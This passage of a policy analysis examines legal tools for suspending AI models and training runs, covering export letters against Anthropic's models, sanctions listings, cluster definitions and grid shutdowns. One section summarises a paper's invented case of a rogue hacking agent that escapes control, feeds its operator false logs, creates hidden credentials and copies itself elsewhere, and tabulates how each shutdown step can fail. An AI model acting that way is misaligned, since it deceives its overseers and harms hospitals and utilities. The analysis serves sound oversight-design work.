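The other company was Amazon, and according to Anthropic the model was Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It gave the exploit task to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

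Anthropic ran those tests and had an interest in the result, but the government did little to rebut them. Kessler said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not a phone call. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

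The best argument for Commerce is that Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind a filter, so even a small hole in the filter is worth taking seriously. But this is a stronger reason to repair the filter than to withdraw the product, and Anthropic did repair it. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests.

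An order could have required this from the start by naming the behaviour to block, much as the AI Kill Switch Act would allow the suspension of a "use pattern". Naming two products was also too narrow if the worry was a capability that other models share. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish the technical parameters that concern it, so that every developer would know the limits.

### Whether remote access is an export

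All three letters rely on the premise that letting someone use a model can count as exporting it. Under the regulations, an export means sending or taking an item out of the country, and a "deemed export" means releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Commerce would therefore have to show that somebody who types a question and reads the answer has received the model.

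There are several arguments against this. The user never sees the weights, architecture or code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 BIS rule under which merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and potential access is not a release either. The industry has also relied on three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Those opinions were still on the BIS website in late June.

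Congress seems to have understood the law in the same way. In January the House voted 369 to 22 for U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let BIS regulate remote access by adding it to the export control statute, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). The bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Its Senate sponsors argued that foreign actors can train models on advanced American chips over the cloud and that BIS "has no authority to require a license", according to the Office of Sen. McCormick (2025). If the invented developer were a foreign company, the same gap would let P1 rent it 30,000 accelerators without a license.

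Commerce has two possible replies. One is that access gradually turns into possession through distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can likewise reconstruct source code, laboriously, from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the rules exclude that version from deemed exports.

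The second reply treats the model's answers as the export. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes an answer that helps someone build software for cyberattacks. An answer does reach the user, but the letter named the models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items those answers would help to make.

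Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He thought weights fit the rules best because they are the technology itself, but users of an online model never receive them. Commerce's case therefore looks fairly strong for employees who handle the weights and weak for everyone else, whose access it mainly wanted to control.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

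A court might have settled the question in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, filed in Washington on 23 June. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and employs developers in Canada, asked the judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It also sought a preliminary injunction, arguing that Commerce had exceeded three statutes, including the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company argued in its complaint that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

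Legion dropped the case once access returned. Its lawyer, in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the issue was whether an agency "can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning". No judge ruled on that question. The order had lasted 18 days, and a suspension that short may often end before a court can rule on it. The next official to issue such an order can cite this one as an example, but will have no court ruling from this case on whether it was legal.

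Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a different set of twelve questions on 18 June, in a letter that Ted Lieu also signed (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice process, whether other models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what criteria would end the restriction and who would decide.

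A good order states how long it lasts and what would end it. The June letter said only "until further notice", so Anthropic had to negotiate without knowing what would get the order lifted. According to DW, the government withdrew the order after Anthropic promised, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials.

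### A version for the invented developer

Suppose the same worry arose about the invented developer's earlier model. A letter like the June one would probably lead the developer to shut off its own service and the copies on both clouds. The training run would continue, and any machines that had been serving the earlier model could be added to it. If the letter covered "the developer's models", foreign engineers might have to leave the run because they handle its weights, but that would be an unintended effect of the wording.

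A clearer order would identify the model by its release date, decide who keeps access by a list of customers instead of by nationality, and let the developer's staff keep using the model so they can repair the safeguards: "From 18:00 on 19 June, the developer must not let anyone use the model it released on 3 February, under any product name, on its own service or through a cloud company. This does not apply to the organisations in Annex A or to the developer's staff, whatever their nationality. Earlier versions are outside this order. The order ends when the Secretary confirms that the safeguards block the technique in Annex B, and in any case on 19 July."

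Export law could not support this clause because it does not let Commerce stop Americans from using a model within the United States. Commerce's June order still had that effect, although the order did not require it.

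## Naming a company or a customer account

When Commerce eased its June order, it replaced a test of nationality with a list of organisations. Sanctions and export controls have used lists for decades. A designation formally lists a named person, company or asset and restricts what others may do with that target. The US Treasury Department's list of blocked persons and the Commerce Department's Entity List are useful templates for a suspension order.

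Neither list gives the government much power over a purely American developer. The Entity List names foreign parties, and the main statute behind Treasury's list, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), applies to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. This example therefore assumes that the invented developer is a foreign company renting machines from P1 and P2 in the United States.

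### What an entry contains

Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, has been on the Entity List since 16 January 2025. Its few-line entry, which GovInfo reproduces, gives the legal name (Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd.), two aliases (Zhipu AI and Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology Co., Ltd.) and an address on the tenth floor of a building on Zhongguancun East Road. Anyone sending Zhipu an item covered by the US export regulations ("subject to the EAR") needs a licence. Commerce reviews applications with a "presumption of denial", so it will normally refuse. According to the accompanying notice, Commerce listed Zhipu because its AI research advances China's military modernisation.

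A developer can be put on this list without breaking any rule. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed notes that Commerce has warned it may list foreign parties for training models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in arms-embargoed countries.

The 2025 entry contains no company registration number and no Chinese characters. Zhipu has since started trading as Z.ai. The restriction still applies because it covers the legal person, not the brand, but a sales clerk who searched the entry for "Z.ai" would find nothing.

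The restriction also may not cover remote use of chips, which might not count as an export. An American company needs a licence to ship Zhipu an accelerator, but it may not need one to rent Zhipu time on an accelerator in Virginia. Zhipu said in a statement translated by Geopolitechs that the listing would "not materially affect" its business. The company had an incentive to say so whether or not it was true, but it has continued to release new models.

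Treasury's list has harsher consequences. In July 2025 its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added Aeza Group, a Russian server rental company that Treasury accused of knowingly hosting ransomware gangs and other criminals. OFAC's entries usually give aliases, addresses, websites and registration or tax numbers, and Aeza's also includes a cryptocurrency address. A short tag shows the entry's sanctions programme.

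Americans must freeze any property of Aeza's that they hold, and they need a licence from OFAC to supply Aeza with money, goods or services, including rented computing. If the invented developer were on Treasury's list, P1 and P2 would both have to cut it off, whereas an entry like Zhipu's might leave both accounts open. A drafter should therefore copy the prohibition that applies to companies on Treasury's list and forbid supplying the service, whether or not anything crosses a border.

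### How a listing extends to subsidiaries

Three men each owned 33 percent of Aeza, and Treasury listed all three along with the company. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly, even if its name is not on any list. If the same three men set up a new hosting firm with the same shares, Americans would be barred from dealing with it from its first day. The rule counts only ownership, so a blocked person who runs a company but owns just 10 percent of it does not cause the company to be blocked.

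The Commerce Department has traditionally relied on names alone. It gave nine other companies in Zhipu's group their own entries, and a tenth that it missed could still have bought American chips under the ordinary rules. On 30 September 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap with its affiliates rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two countries, so it reflects diplomacy more than a judgment of the rule.

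The two approaches give very different results for the same group of companies. Suppose the developer owns 60 percent of a research company, R, which owns 50 percent of a computing company, C. C owns 40 percent of a trading company, T, and another company owns a further 15 percent of T. All are foreign, and only the developer and the company with the 15 percent stake are on the list.

| Company | Owners that count | Treasury's 50 percent rule | Entity List in December 2026 | Entity List if the affiliates rule returns |
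|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | Developer, 60% | Blocked | Not covered | Covered |
| C | R, 50% | Blocked | Not covered | Covered |
| T | C, 40%, and another listed company, 15% | Blocked | Not covered | Covered |

OFAC works down the chain one company at a time rather than multiplying the shares, so once R is blocked, R's whole 50 percent of C counts. Multiplying would give the developer 30 percent of C and only 12 percent of T.

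The weakness of this method is that a small change in ownership can unblock a company. If R sells 1 percent of C to an outsider, R's share falls to 49 percent and C is no longer blocked. C's stake in T then stops counting, so the counted ownership of T falls to 15 percent and T is no longer blocked either. Either company could open an account with P2 the next day.

A drafter could lower the threshold to 25 percent, add a test of control, or both. Either change would catch more evasion but would be harder for P1 to apply, because control is seldom on record, while shareholdings often are. Under the affiliates rule, a seller needed a licence if it knew that a buyer had a listed owner but could not find out how large the stake was. The same rule in a suspension order would give the customer a strong reason to disclose its owners' stakes.

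### From a company to its accounts

P1 has 201 customers and probably knows each of them. Finding a target's accounts is harder at a large cloud company because one developer may have dozens, with separate ones for research, its products and a team in another country. An engineer may have opened one with a personal credit card. Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 defined an account as "a formal business relationship" for providing computing, with recorded transactions. This is a good definition for a suspension order to copy because it covers all the logins and projects under one contract.

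A reseller rents machines from the provider and rents them out again under its own brand, so the provider's contract and invoices name the reseller. If the developer rents 5,000 of its accelerators through such a firm, P1 won't find them by searching its customer list. Executive Order 13984 therefore treats a "Reseller Account" as a separate category. A suspension order should do the same and require resellers to check their own customers.

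A shell company is even harder to name, because somebody has set it up to hide the connection. Treasury says that after it listed Aeza in July 2025, Aeza moved its internet addresses to a British company called Hypercore. Treasury listed Hypercore that November, 141 days after Aeza. The invented training run takes 39 days, so it could finish long before an order named the shell company.

Some signs can reveal a shell company sooner. BIS has published guidance on them for sellers of advanced chips, and a cloud company could also use much of it. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, mentions checking when the customer was incorporated, whether its address is a mail centre or virtual office, whether it shares an address with a listed party, and whether its business has any obvious need to train AI models. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a seller who ignores such a red flag may give the government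 evidence that it had "reason to know" of a violation.

The same checks also produce false matches. Four of the ten Zhipu group companies have addresses in Building 9 at 1 Zhongguancun East Road, and two of them share Room 801. A new customer in Room 801 deserves close scrutiny, but one on another floor may just be another tenant. If a large cloud provider has a million customers and its screening wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff must clear 1,000 innocent customers while they look for perhaps three real accounts. An order that requires immediate closure on any match would cut off all 1,000 innocent customers. A better order would have the provider freeze new accelerator rentals when it finds a partial match, and close the account only once it has confirmed who the customer is.

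### The identity rule that never came into force

All this depends on the provider knowing who its customers are, which American law does not generally require. Sanctions penalize companies that serve a blocked person, which gives them a reason to screen names, but they do not prescribe how a cloud company must identify its customers.

Commerce tried to fill the gap. Executive Order 13984 told it to write rules for verifying foreign customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is the resulting proposal, published that January. Cloud companies had told Commerce that they collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally wanted an email address and a means of payment. Under the proposal, every American provider would have had to collect:

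- the customer's name and address
- the means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet addresses used to reach or manage the account

The provider would also have had to identify beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own at least 25 percent of the customer or exercise substantial control over it, and verify the identities of foreign customers and foreign owners by a method it chose. Its written programme would have had to explain when the provider would refuse or close an account if verification failed, and what a legitimate customer could do about a mistake. American resellers would have counted as providers, and foreign resellers would have had to run similar checks. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks.

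This approach had two gaps. Providers did not have to verify American customers unless a foreign beneficial owner appeared or the account was resold to a foreigner, so a Delaware shell with a cooperative American director might have gone unverified. The ownership test also applied to each individual separately, so five foreigners with 20 percent each would have escaped it unless one of them had substantial control. Treasury's rule would have added their shares together if all five were blocked.

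The industry objected more to the principle. According to The Record, cloud companies complained of the cost and argued that sophisticated attackers would fool them with fake identities. The Institute for Security and Technology also pointed to the downsides of identity checks, and was developing an alternative in which providers could earn an exemption by running programmes to deter abuse. The fake-identity argument is good when hackers rent a few servers for a week, but much weaker when a customer rents 30,000 accelerators. A customer of that size negotiates a contract, pays a very large bill and talks to the provider's engineers, all of which is hard to do under a false name.

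Commerce never issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, which was the basis for the reports on training runs. He left in place the identity order, which he had signed at the end of his first term. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* calls the lack of oversight of cloud customers a "glaring gap". The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, one of the largest providers, renewed his call in December for the government to require providers to screen customers who develop AI and report suspicious behaviour.

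Executive Order 13984 also provides for the most direct power over accounts in American law, which would let Commerce forbid providers to open or maintain an account for a foreign person who uses American computing for malicious cyber activity. But Commerce can't impose such a ban until 180 days after it issues the final identity rules, and it hasn't issued them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 Nvidia H100s. The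 data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership, so many large providers abroad will have a record of who owns their customers, which a later suspension order could use.

### Whether a list can name software

A government might prefer to list the model itself instead of the company. Treasury attempted something similar with Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit cryptocurrency into a shared pool on the Ethereum network and later withdraw the same amount to a new address. Programs stored on the network, called smart contracts, carry out the transfers automatically. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up the ability to change or remove the main contracts, so nobody can switch them off.

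OFAC listed Tornado Cash in August 2022. Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The entry looked much like one for a company, with two aliases and a website, but it also contained a long list of Ethereum addresses, many of them those of the software's smart contracts. The listing made it illegal for Americans to use the software.

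Six users sued and lost in a Texas district court, but in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. IEEPA lets the president block "property", and the court reasoned that property is something a person can own and keep others from using. Nobody can keep others from using a program that no one can change or remove, so the court concluded that the unchangeable contracts are not property.

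Treasury's fallback argument was that the programs were contracts or services, which its own regulations count as property. The judges rejected both claims. A contract needs at least two parties, and there was no longer anyone behind these programs to agree with. The court considered the programs tools that someone might use in performing a service, rather than services themselves. It acknowledged that the software had helped dangerous people, and left it to Congress to update the statute.

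Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025, and the next month the district court barred the department from enforcing the designation again. Roman Semenov, one of the founders, stayed on the list. Although the listing could scare users away, it could not stop the contracts, which kept running throughout.

How far this ruling would protect an AI model depends on where the model is. The invented developer's unfinished model is on machines that the developer and its providers control, and they can exclude anyone from it, so it looks like property in the court's sense. Even a downloaded copy of the smaller public model is on somebody's computer, and that person can delete it or deny others access. In this respect, weights are unlike the Tornado Cash contracts. But nobody controls all the copies together, so an entry that listed "the model", wherever it might be, would invite the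 same objection.

IEEPA also does not let the president restrict trade in "information or informational materials", and a developer would surely argue that published weights, as a public file of numbers, qualify. *Van Loon* binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and a new statute could avoid both that ruling and the information exemption. Until there is one, a government has a stronger legal basis for listing the people and companies that run a model.

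### Licences and ways off the list

Both systems allow exceptions. A specific licence lets one applicant do one thing. A general licence, which OFAC publishes, lets anyone carry out a described kind of transaction without applying. Many sanctions programmes have general licences for legal representation and emergency medical care.

In April 2018, OFAC listed the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and companies including the aluminium maker Rusal. It also issued general licences that let customers maintain or wind down existing contracts. This was reasonable because Rusal supplied manufacturers around the world that had done nothing wrong.

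An order against a developer also needs a general licence, which could allow everyone to keep storing data, protect the weights and help government inspectors. Without it, P1 might delete the developer's stored data for fear that storage was a forbidden service, and a security company might stop guarding the weights. The licence should describe these activities narrowly. If it permitted "maintenance of existing models", a developer could describe further training as maintenance.

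OFAC removed Rusal and its parent company, En+, from its list in January 2019, after Deripaska cut his stake in En+ from about 70 percent to under 45 percent and accepted limits on his control. OFAC's procedure expressly lets a listed party seek removal by proposing remedies such as a reorganisation or the resignation of particular people. A comparable remedy for an AI developer might be to hand its checkpoints to an independent custodian.

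An interagency committee can add a party to Commerce's list by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote. This rule suits a long-running dispute with a foreign arms supplier. In an emergency suspension, which officials may order on thin evidence, it would let one department keep the order in force after all the others had concluded that the danger had passed.

Removal can nevertheless be quick when the government wants it. The Chinese business magazine Caixin (2025) reported that Arrow Electronics, an electronic parts distributor, won BIS's approval to resume normal business ten days after it took corrective action. Sometimes the listed party does not have to change. When Commerce removed three Indian nuclear organisations in January 2025, it emphasised the benefits of closer energy cooperation with India in its notice. Commerce kept certain reactors and fuel plants in the same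 entry, which shows that an entry can name a facility separately from the organisation that runs it.

### How a listing would affect the invented run

One large advantage of a listing over an order addressed to P1 is that it binds every provider within the government's jurisdiction at once, so the developer cannot rent replacements from P1's competitors. If the listing takes effect on day 20, P1 and P2 both withdraw their machines, and the developer is left with its own 10,000 accelerators. The remaining work then takes about 111 days instead of 19. Closing only the account at P1 would extend it to 37 days.

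On the five tests, a listing does well on recognition as long as the provider knows its customer, and P1 can close the account within hours and show an inspector that it is closed. The listing does badly on coverage. The developer's own cluster keeps running if the developer can still buy electricity. Worse, the developer could sell its latest checkpoint to an unrelated company, which could then finish the dangerous run on P1's machines without breaching the order, because the listing restricts only the developer.

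It also covers too much. A full Treasury-style block would stop the developer's payroll system and its safety research along with the run. P1 cannot see what a job is for, but it does know which of its machines are accelerators, so an order can at least leave ordinary computing alone:

"From 18:00 on 1 March, no provider or reseller may supply accelerators to the developer (company number 4471902), to any company in which it owns 50 percent or more, directly or through other such companies, or to anyone whom the provider or reseller knows or has reason to know is acting for them. This applies to every account, under any name. A resemblance to a name or address in Annex A is a reason to investigate an account but not, by itself, to close it. Anyone may continue to store the developer's data, protect its model weights and supply computing that uses no accelerators. The Secretary must answer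 any request for removal from the developer, or from a customer cut off by mistake, within five working days and give reasons."

The words "acting for them" would cover a shell company that continues the run on the developer's behalf, but not a genuine buyer of the checkpoint. To stop the buyer as well, the order would have to describe the machines or the run.

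## Naming a data centre or a cluster

Unlike a listing, an order that describes machines can cover the developer's own 10,000 accelerators and a buyer of the checkpoint who continues the run on the named hardware. A drafter can describe the machines by their location, serial numbers, power use or computing capacity.

### From a street address to a serial number

An address is the easiest description to write, and inspectors and the power company can use it to find the site. But one address may cover buildings for several companies, as the Abilene campus showed, so an order should also give the building's number and attach a site plan.

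A hall is a room full of racks, often with its own power and cooling equipment, so an operator can shut one hall and leave the next running. An order that names halls affects fewer other customers when the provider has grouped the developer's accelerators together. If the developer's 30,000 accelerators at P1 fill three halls of 10,000, an order can close those three without affecting anyone else. But if the provider has spread them evenly over the site's ten halls, stopping them all this way means closing the whole site.

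Serial numbers are more exact. An annex could list all 30,000 accelerators, and an inspector could check them with a scanner. But P1 could move the job to 30,000 unlisted accelerators and still comply. Chips also fail, and their replacements would not be on the list. A serial list is therefore a poor way to define what must stop, though it is useful for checking that hardware has not been moved.

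Power use is harder to hide because the utility meters it. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling, P1's site draws about 140 megawatts (MW) and the developer's own cluster about 14 MW. An order against every data centre above 100 MW would stop P1's 200 other customers but miss the developer's cluster. A meter also cannot distinguish AI from other computing. According to the grid operator PJM, the standards body NERC has tentatively defined "computational load" as power demand from information technology equipment. That definition would include a cryptocurrency mine.

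### Two definitions of a cluster

A government that does not know every site can describe the hardware by its capacity and leave owners to work out whether they are covered. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, did this for a reporting duty. The duty covered clusters of machines in one data centre, connected at over 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second.

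The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, set a far lower threshold. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. Article II of the draft treaty defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips with more combined computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s. Chips count together if they are in the same place, have more than 25 gigabits a second of total bandwidth between servers, or are networked to work together.

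The 2023 threshold is about 6,300 times as high. If the invented accelerators are H100s, the two definitions give these results:

| Hardware | 2023 executive order | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| P1's whole site (100,000) | Depends on the number format | Covered |
| Developer's share of P1 (30,000) | Not covered by itself | Covered |
| Developer's own cluster (10,000) | Not covered | Covered |
| Average co-tenant at P1 (350) | Not covered by itself | Covered |
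| Two eight-chip servers in a building of their own (16) | Not covered | Not covered |

Whether P1's site exceeds the 2023 threshold depends on the number format. An H100 can do at most 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, about twice the rate assumed for the invented run. At that rate the site can do 9.9×10¹⁹ operations a second, one percent below the threshold. On 8-bit numbers the chips are about twice as fast, which puts the site well above it. The executive order did not specify a format. *Article II* multiplies the speed by the length of the numbers, so halving the length and doubling the speed leaves the result unchanged. A suspension order should use the same method.

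The drafters of an emergency order should not copy the threshold of 16 without considering who would have to stop. The institute chose a low number because it wants almost all AI hardware under supervision. An order that named "every covered chip cluster" as its target would shut down university laboratories and small companies across the country.

Sixteen H100 chips may be enough to run a dangerous model. Stored at one byte per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the weights, and 16 leave some room for the working data. Somebody with a copy of the model could run it on two servers that together draw about 22 kilowatts. Many more places could run the model than could have trained it, and they are smaller and harder to notice.

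### Why officials cannot quickly cut the power

Such places are the subject of a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*. It finds that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut its electricity quickly. Cutting the power is the last of six responses that the paper arranges as the rungs of a ladder:

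| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on other people's machines |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or is compromised |
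| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the building's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system moves abroad |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, fine-tunes it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The developer has no control over the altered agent or the machines it runs on, so rung 3 fails. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing account, and collects money disguised as consulting fees. The firm notices nothing because the agent supplies it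 with false logs.

An order against an account would be hard to write here because the account is genuine and nobody has a complete list of what the agent can access, but the building is known. According to the paper, officials would most want a power cut in this situation, where a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware they can identify. In a much worse emergency, they might ignore the legal obstacles.

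The paper identifies five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of physically locating the agent, on-site backup power, and uncertainty about which institution may act and under what law. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that electricity law does not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order the disconnection, but the agent might have copied itself elsewhere by then.

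Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to stop an agent that can re-establish itself faster than officials can find it and issue an order. This limits the paper's own scenario, because an agent with credentials at several hundred organisations would have many places to try. A power cut is useful only if officials act before the agent re-establishes itself, so the slowness of the courts is a serious problem.

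The paper also criticises current policy proposals for focusing on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The criticism is mostly fair. The AI Kill Switch Act places no duty on a company like P1, but the rejected British amendment NC12 would have required data centres to install shutdown equipment.

### Backup power

Disconnecting a data centre from the grid usually starts its backup system. Batteries, or at some sites a heavy spinning flywheel, supply power immediately until diesel generators start. Operators install these systems so that a power failure won't interrupt their customers' work, but they would keep a rogue AI system running just as well.

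Other sites don't depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the risk-analysis firm Occam Edge tracks 12 projects whose main power supply is on site, with about 10,600 MW of announced capacity. In July a small off-grid data centre in Virginia switched to diesel when a fault stopped its gas turbines for 24 hours. An order to the local utility would not have affected it.

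The operator is therefore the better addressee (rung 4), since it can shut off the racks regardless of their power source. If the operator refuses, officials need the authority to enter the building and shut off the racks themselves, because a utility worker at the substation cannot turn off the generators.

### Energy orders that reach data centres

The US government already issues emergency orders to data centres as users of electricity. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) allowed the grid operator PJM to direct backup generators at data centres and other "large load" sites to run as a last resort before or during rolling blackouts, leaving more grid power for homes. The order covered three hot days in May. The department had issued a similar one for a winter storm in January and issued more in July.

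PJM nearly used this power on the evening of 2 July, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026). In February, Florida used about 300 MW of backup generation under emergency orders, some of it from hundreds of supermarkets. In *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn expects data-centre companies to focus more on interruptions when they negotiate contracts. Those contracts could also specify what P1 owes its customers if a suspension order closes a hall.

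These orders take a site off the grid but keep its computers running, so they cannot suspend AI work. Their legal basis, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, would be hard to apply to a suspension. It lets the Energy Secretary require the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity in an emergency such as a shortage. The statute also covers emergencies from "other causes", and a Secretary could argue that an AI system attacking the grid is one of them. But the listed remedies do not seem to include ordering a customer to stop using electricity, including electricity from its own generators.

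The energy orders are much better drafted than Commerce's June letter to Anthropic. The May order identifies a class of equipment, the condition that activates the power and the companies that must help. It exempts generators serving critical needs, such as those at hospitals, emergency call centres and water plants. PJM must report within a day which generators it used, and the order expires at 11:59 pm on a stated date.

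The order describes its target more loosely. It does not say how many megawatts make a "large load", and NERC had listed the definition of that term as an open question in January 2025. This matters less when PJM contacts each site than it would if owners had to decide for themselves whether they were covered. The main instruction in the 3 July extension also omits the words about data centres and large loads, so read by itself it covers any non-exempt backup generator in the region, including a homeowner's. The rest of the document makes the intention clear, but a suspension order should name its target in the main instruction so that a court does not have to look elsewhere for it.

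### What a sudden stop does to the grid

Grid operators must keep generation and demand in balance from second to second. If a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, generation briefly exceeds demand, so the frequency of the current rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage rises too, because the lines are carrying less power.

On 10 July 2024, a failed lightning arrestor on a high-voltage line in Virginia caused six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. Many of the nearby data centres had controls that counted such disturbances and, after three within a minute, typically switched the site to backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, most of it at the third fault, and much of it did not return for hours.

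The grid's frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7 percent above nominal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting equipment that supports voltage. NERC concluded that neither had reached a dangerous level, but that the risk would grow with the size of such losses.

On 22 July 2026, another line fault in Northern Virginia cut demand by about 3,800 MW, the largest loss of this kind in PJM's history. When the first data centres disconnected, the voltage rose enough to disconnect a second group of about 1,100 MW. 404 Media reported flickering lights from Washington to Chicago. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, less than the 30 minutes the standard allows.

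P1's 140 MW is less than a tenth of the 2024 loss, so closing its site alone would probably cause little trouble. Stopping every large data centre in Northern Virginia in the same minute could be dangerous. For orders on that scale, the grid operator needs advance notice and the sites should stop in stages. A rogue agent could use the extra minutes to escape, so officials should cut its network connections first. Restarting also needs a schedule, since NERC warns that a large load returning all at once can upset the grid's balance.

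### When the building is the right target

If an attack comes from machines rented through a reseller and two shell companies, tracing the owner could take weeks, but officials can issue an order against the building without waiting. A building is also a good target when officials know the tenant but neither the tenant nor the operator will cooperate. Either order may harm co-tenants, which is a reason to name a hall or a set of racks instead if officials can find the right one.

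The choice is easier when a site has only one user. Anthropic took the full capacity of Colossus 1, for example, so an order to close that data centre would affect no other AI developer. The invented developer's own cluster is similar, and an order to cloud providers would not affect the part of the run there.

If a new statute allowed it, the clause for that cluster might read:

"From 18:00 on 1 March, no accelerator in Building 2 at the address in Annex A may do any computing, whoever owns, rents or controls it. This includes accelerators brought into the building later. By that time the operator must stop every job and disconnect the accelerators from all sources of power, including the grid, batteries and on-site generators. Storage, cooling, fire protection and security may keep their power. Nobody may remove an accelerator listed in Annex B without the Secretary's written consent. If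 the operator has not complied by 18:30, inspectors may enter and disconnect the accelerators. The operator must tell the grid operator before disconnecting the accelerators and agree a schedule with it before restarting them, but neither duty extends the deadline."

Annex B lists the serial numbers only to show whether anyone has moved the machines, so a missing number would not exempt an accelerator from the shutdown. If P1 and P2 withdraw their 50,000 accelerators at the same time, the run loses all 60,000. But the developer still has the checkpoint and could load it in a building the order does not name.

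## Protecting other customers on the same infrastructure

Providers divide their equipment among many customers, an arrangement called multi-tenancy. An order that closes a building therefore also stops customers who are not suspected of anything. Officials can often avoid this if they know what the customers share. Police, courts and regulators have dealt with this problem many times for websites and stored files, often with bad results.

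### What customers share

On ordinary servers, software called a hypervisor splits one physical machine into several virtual machines, each of which works like a separate computer. A server might run 20 of them for 20 customers. The provider can stop one with a command and leave the other 19 running, but an official who carries the server away stops all 20.

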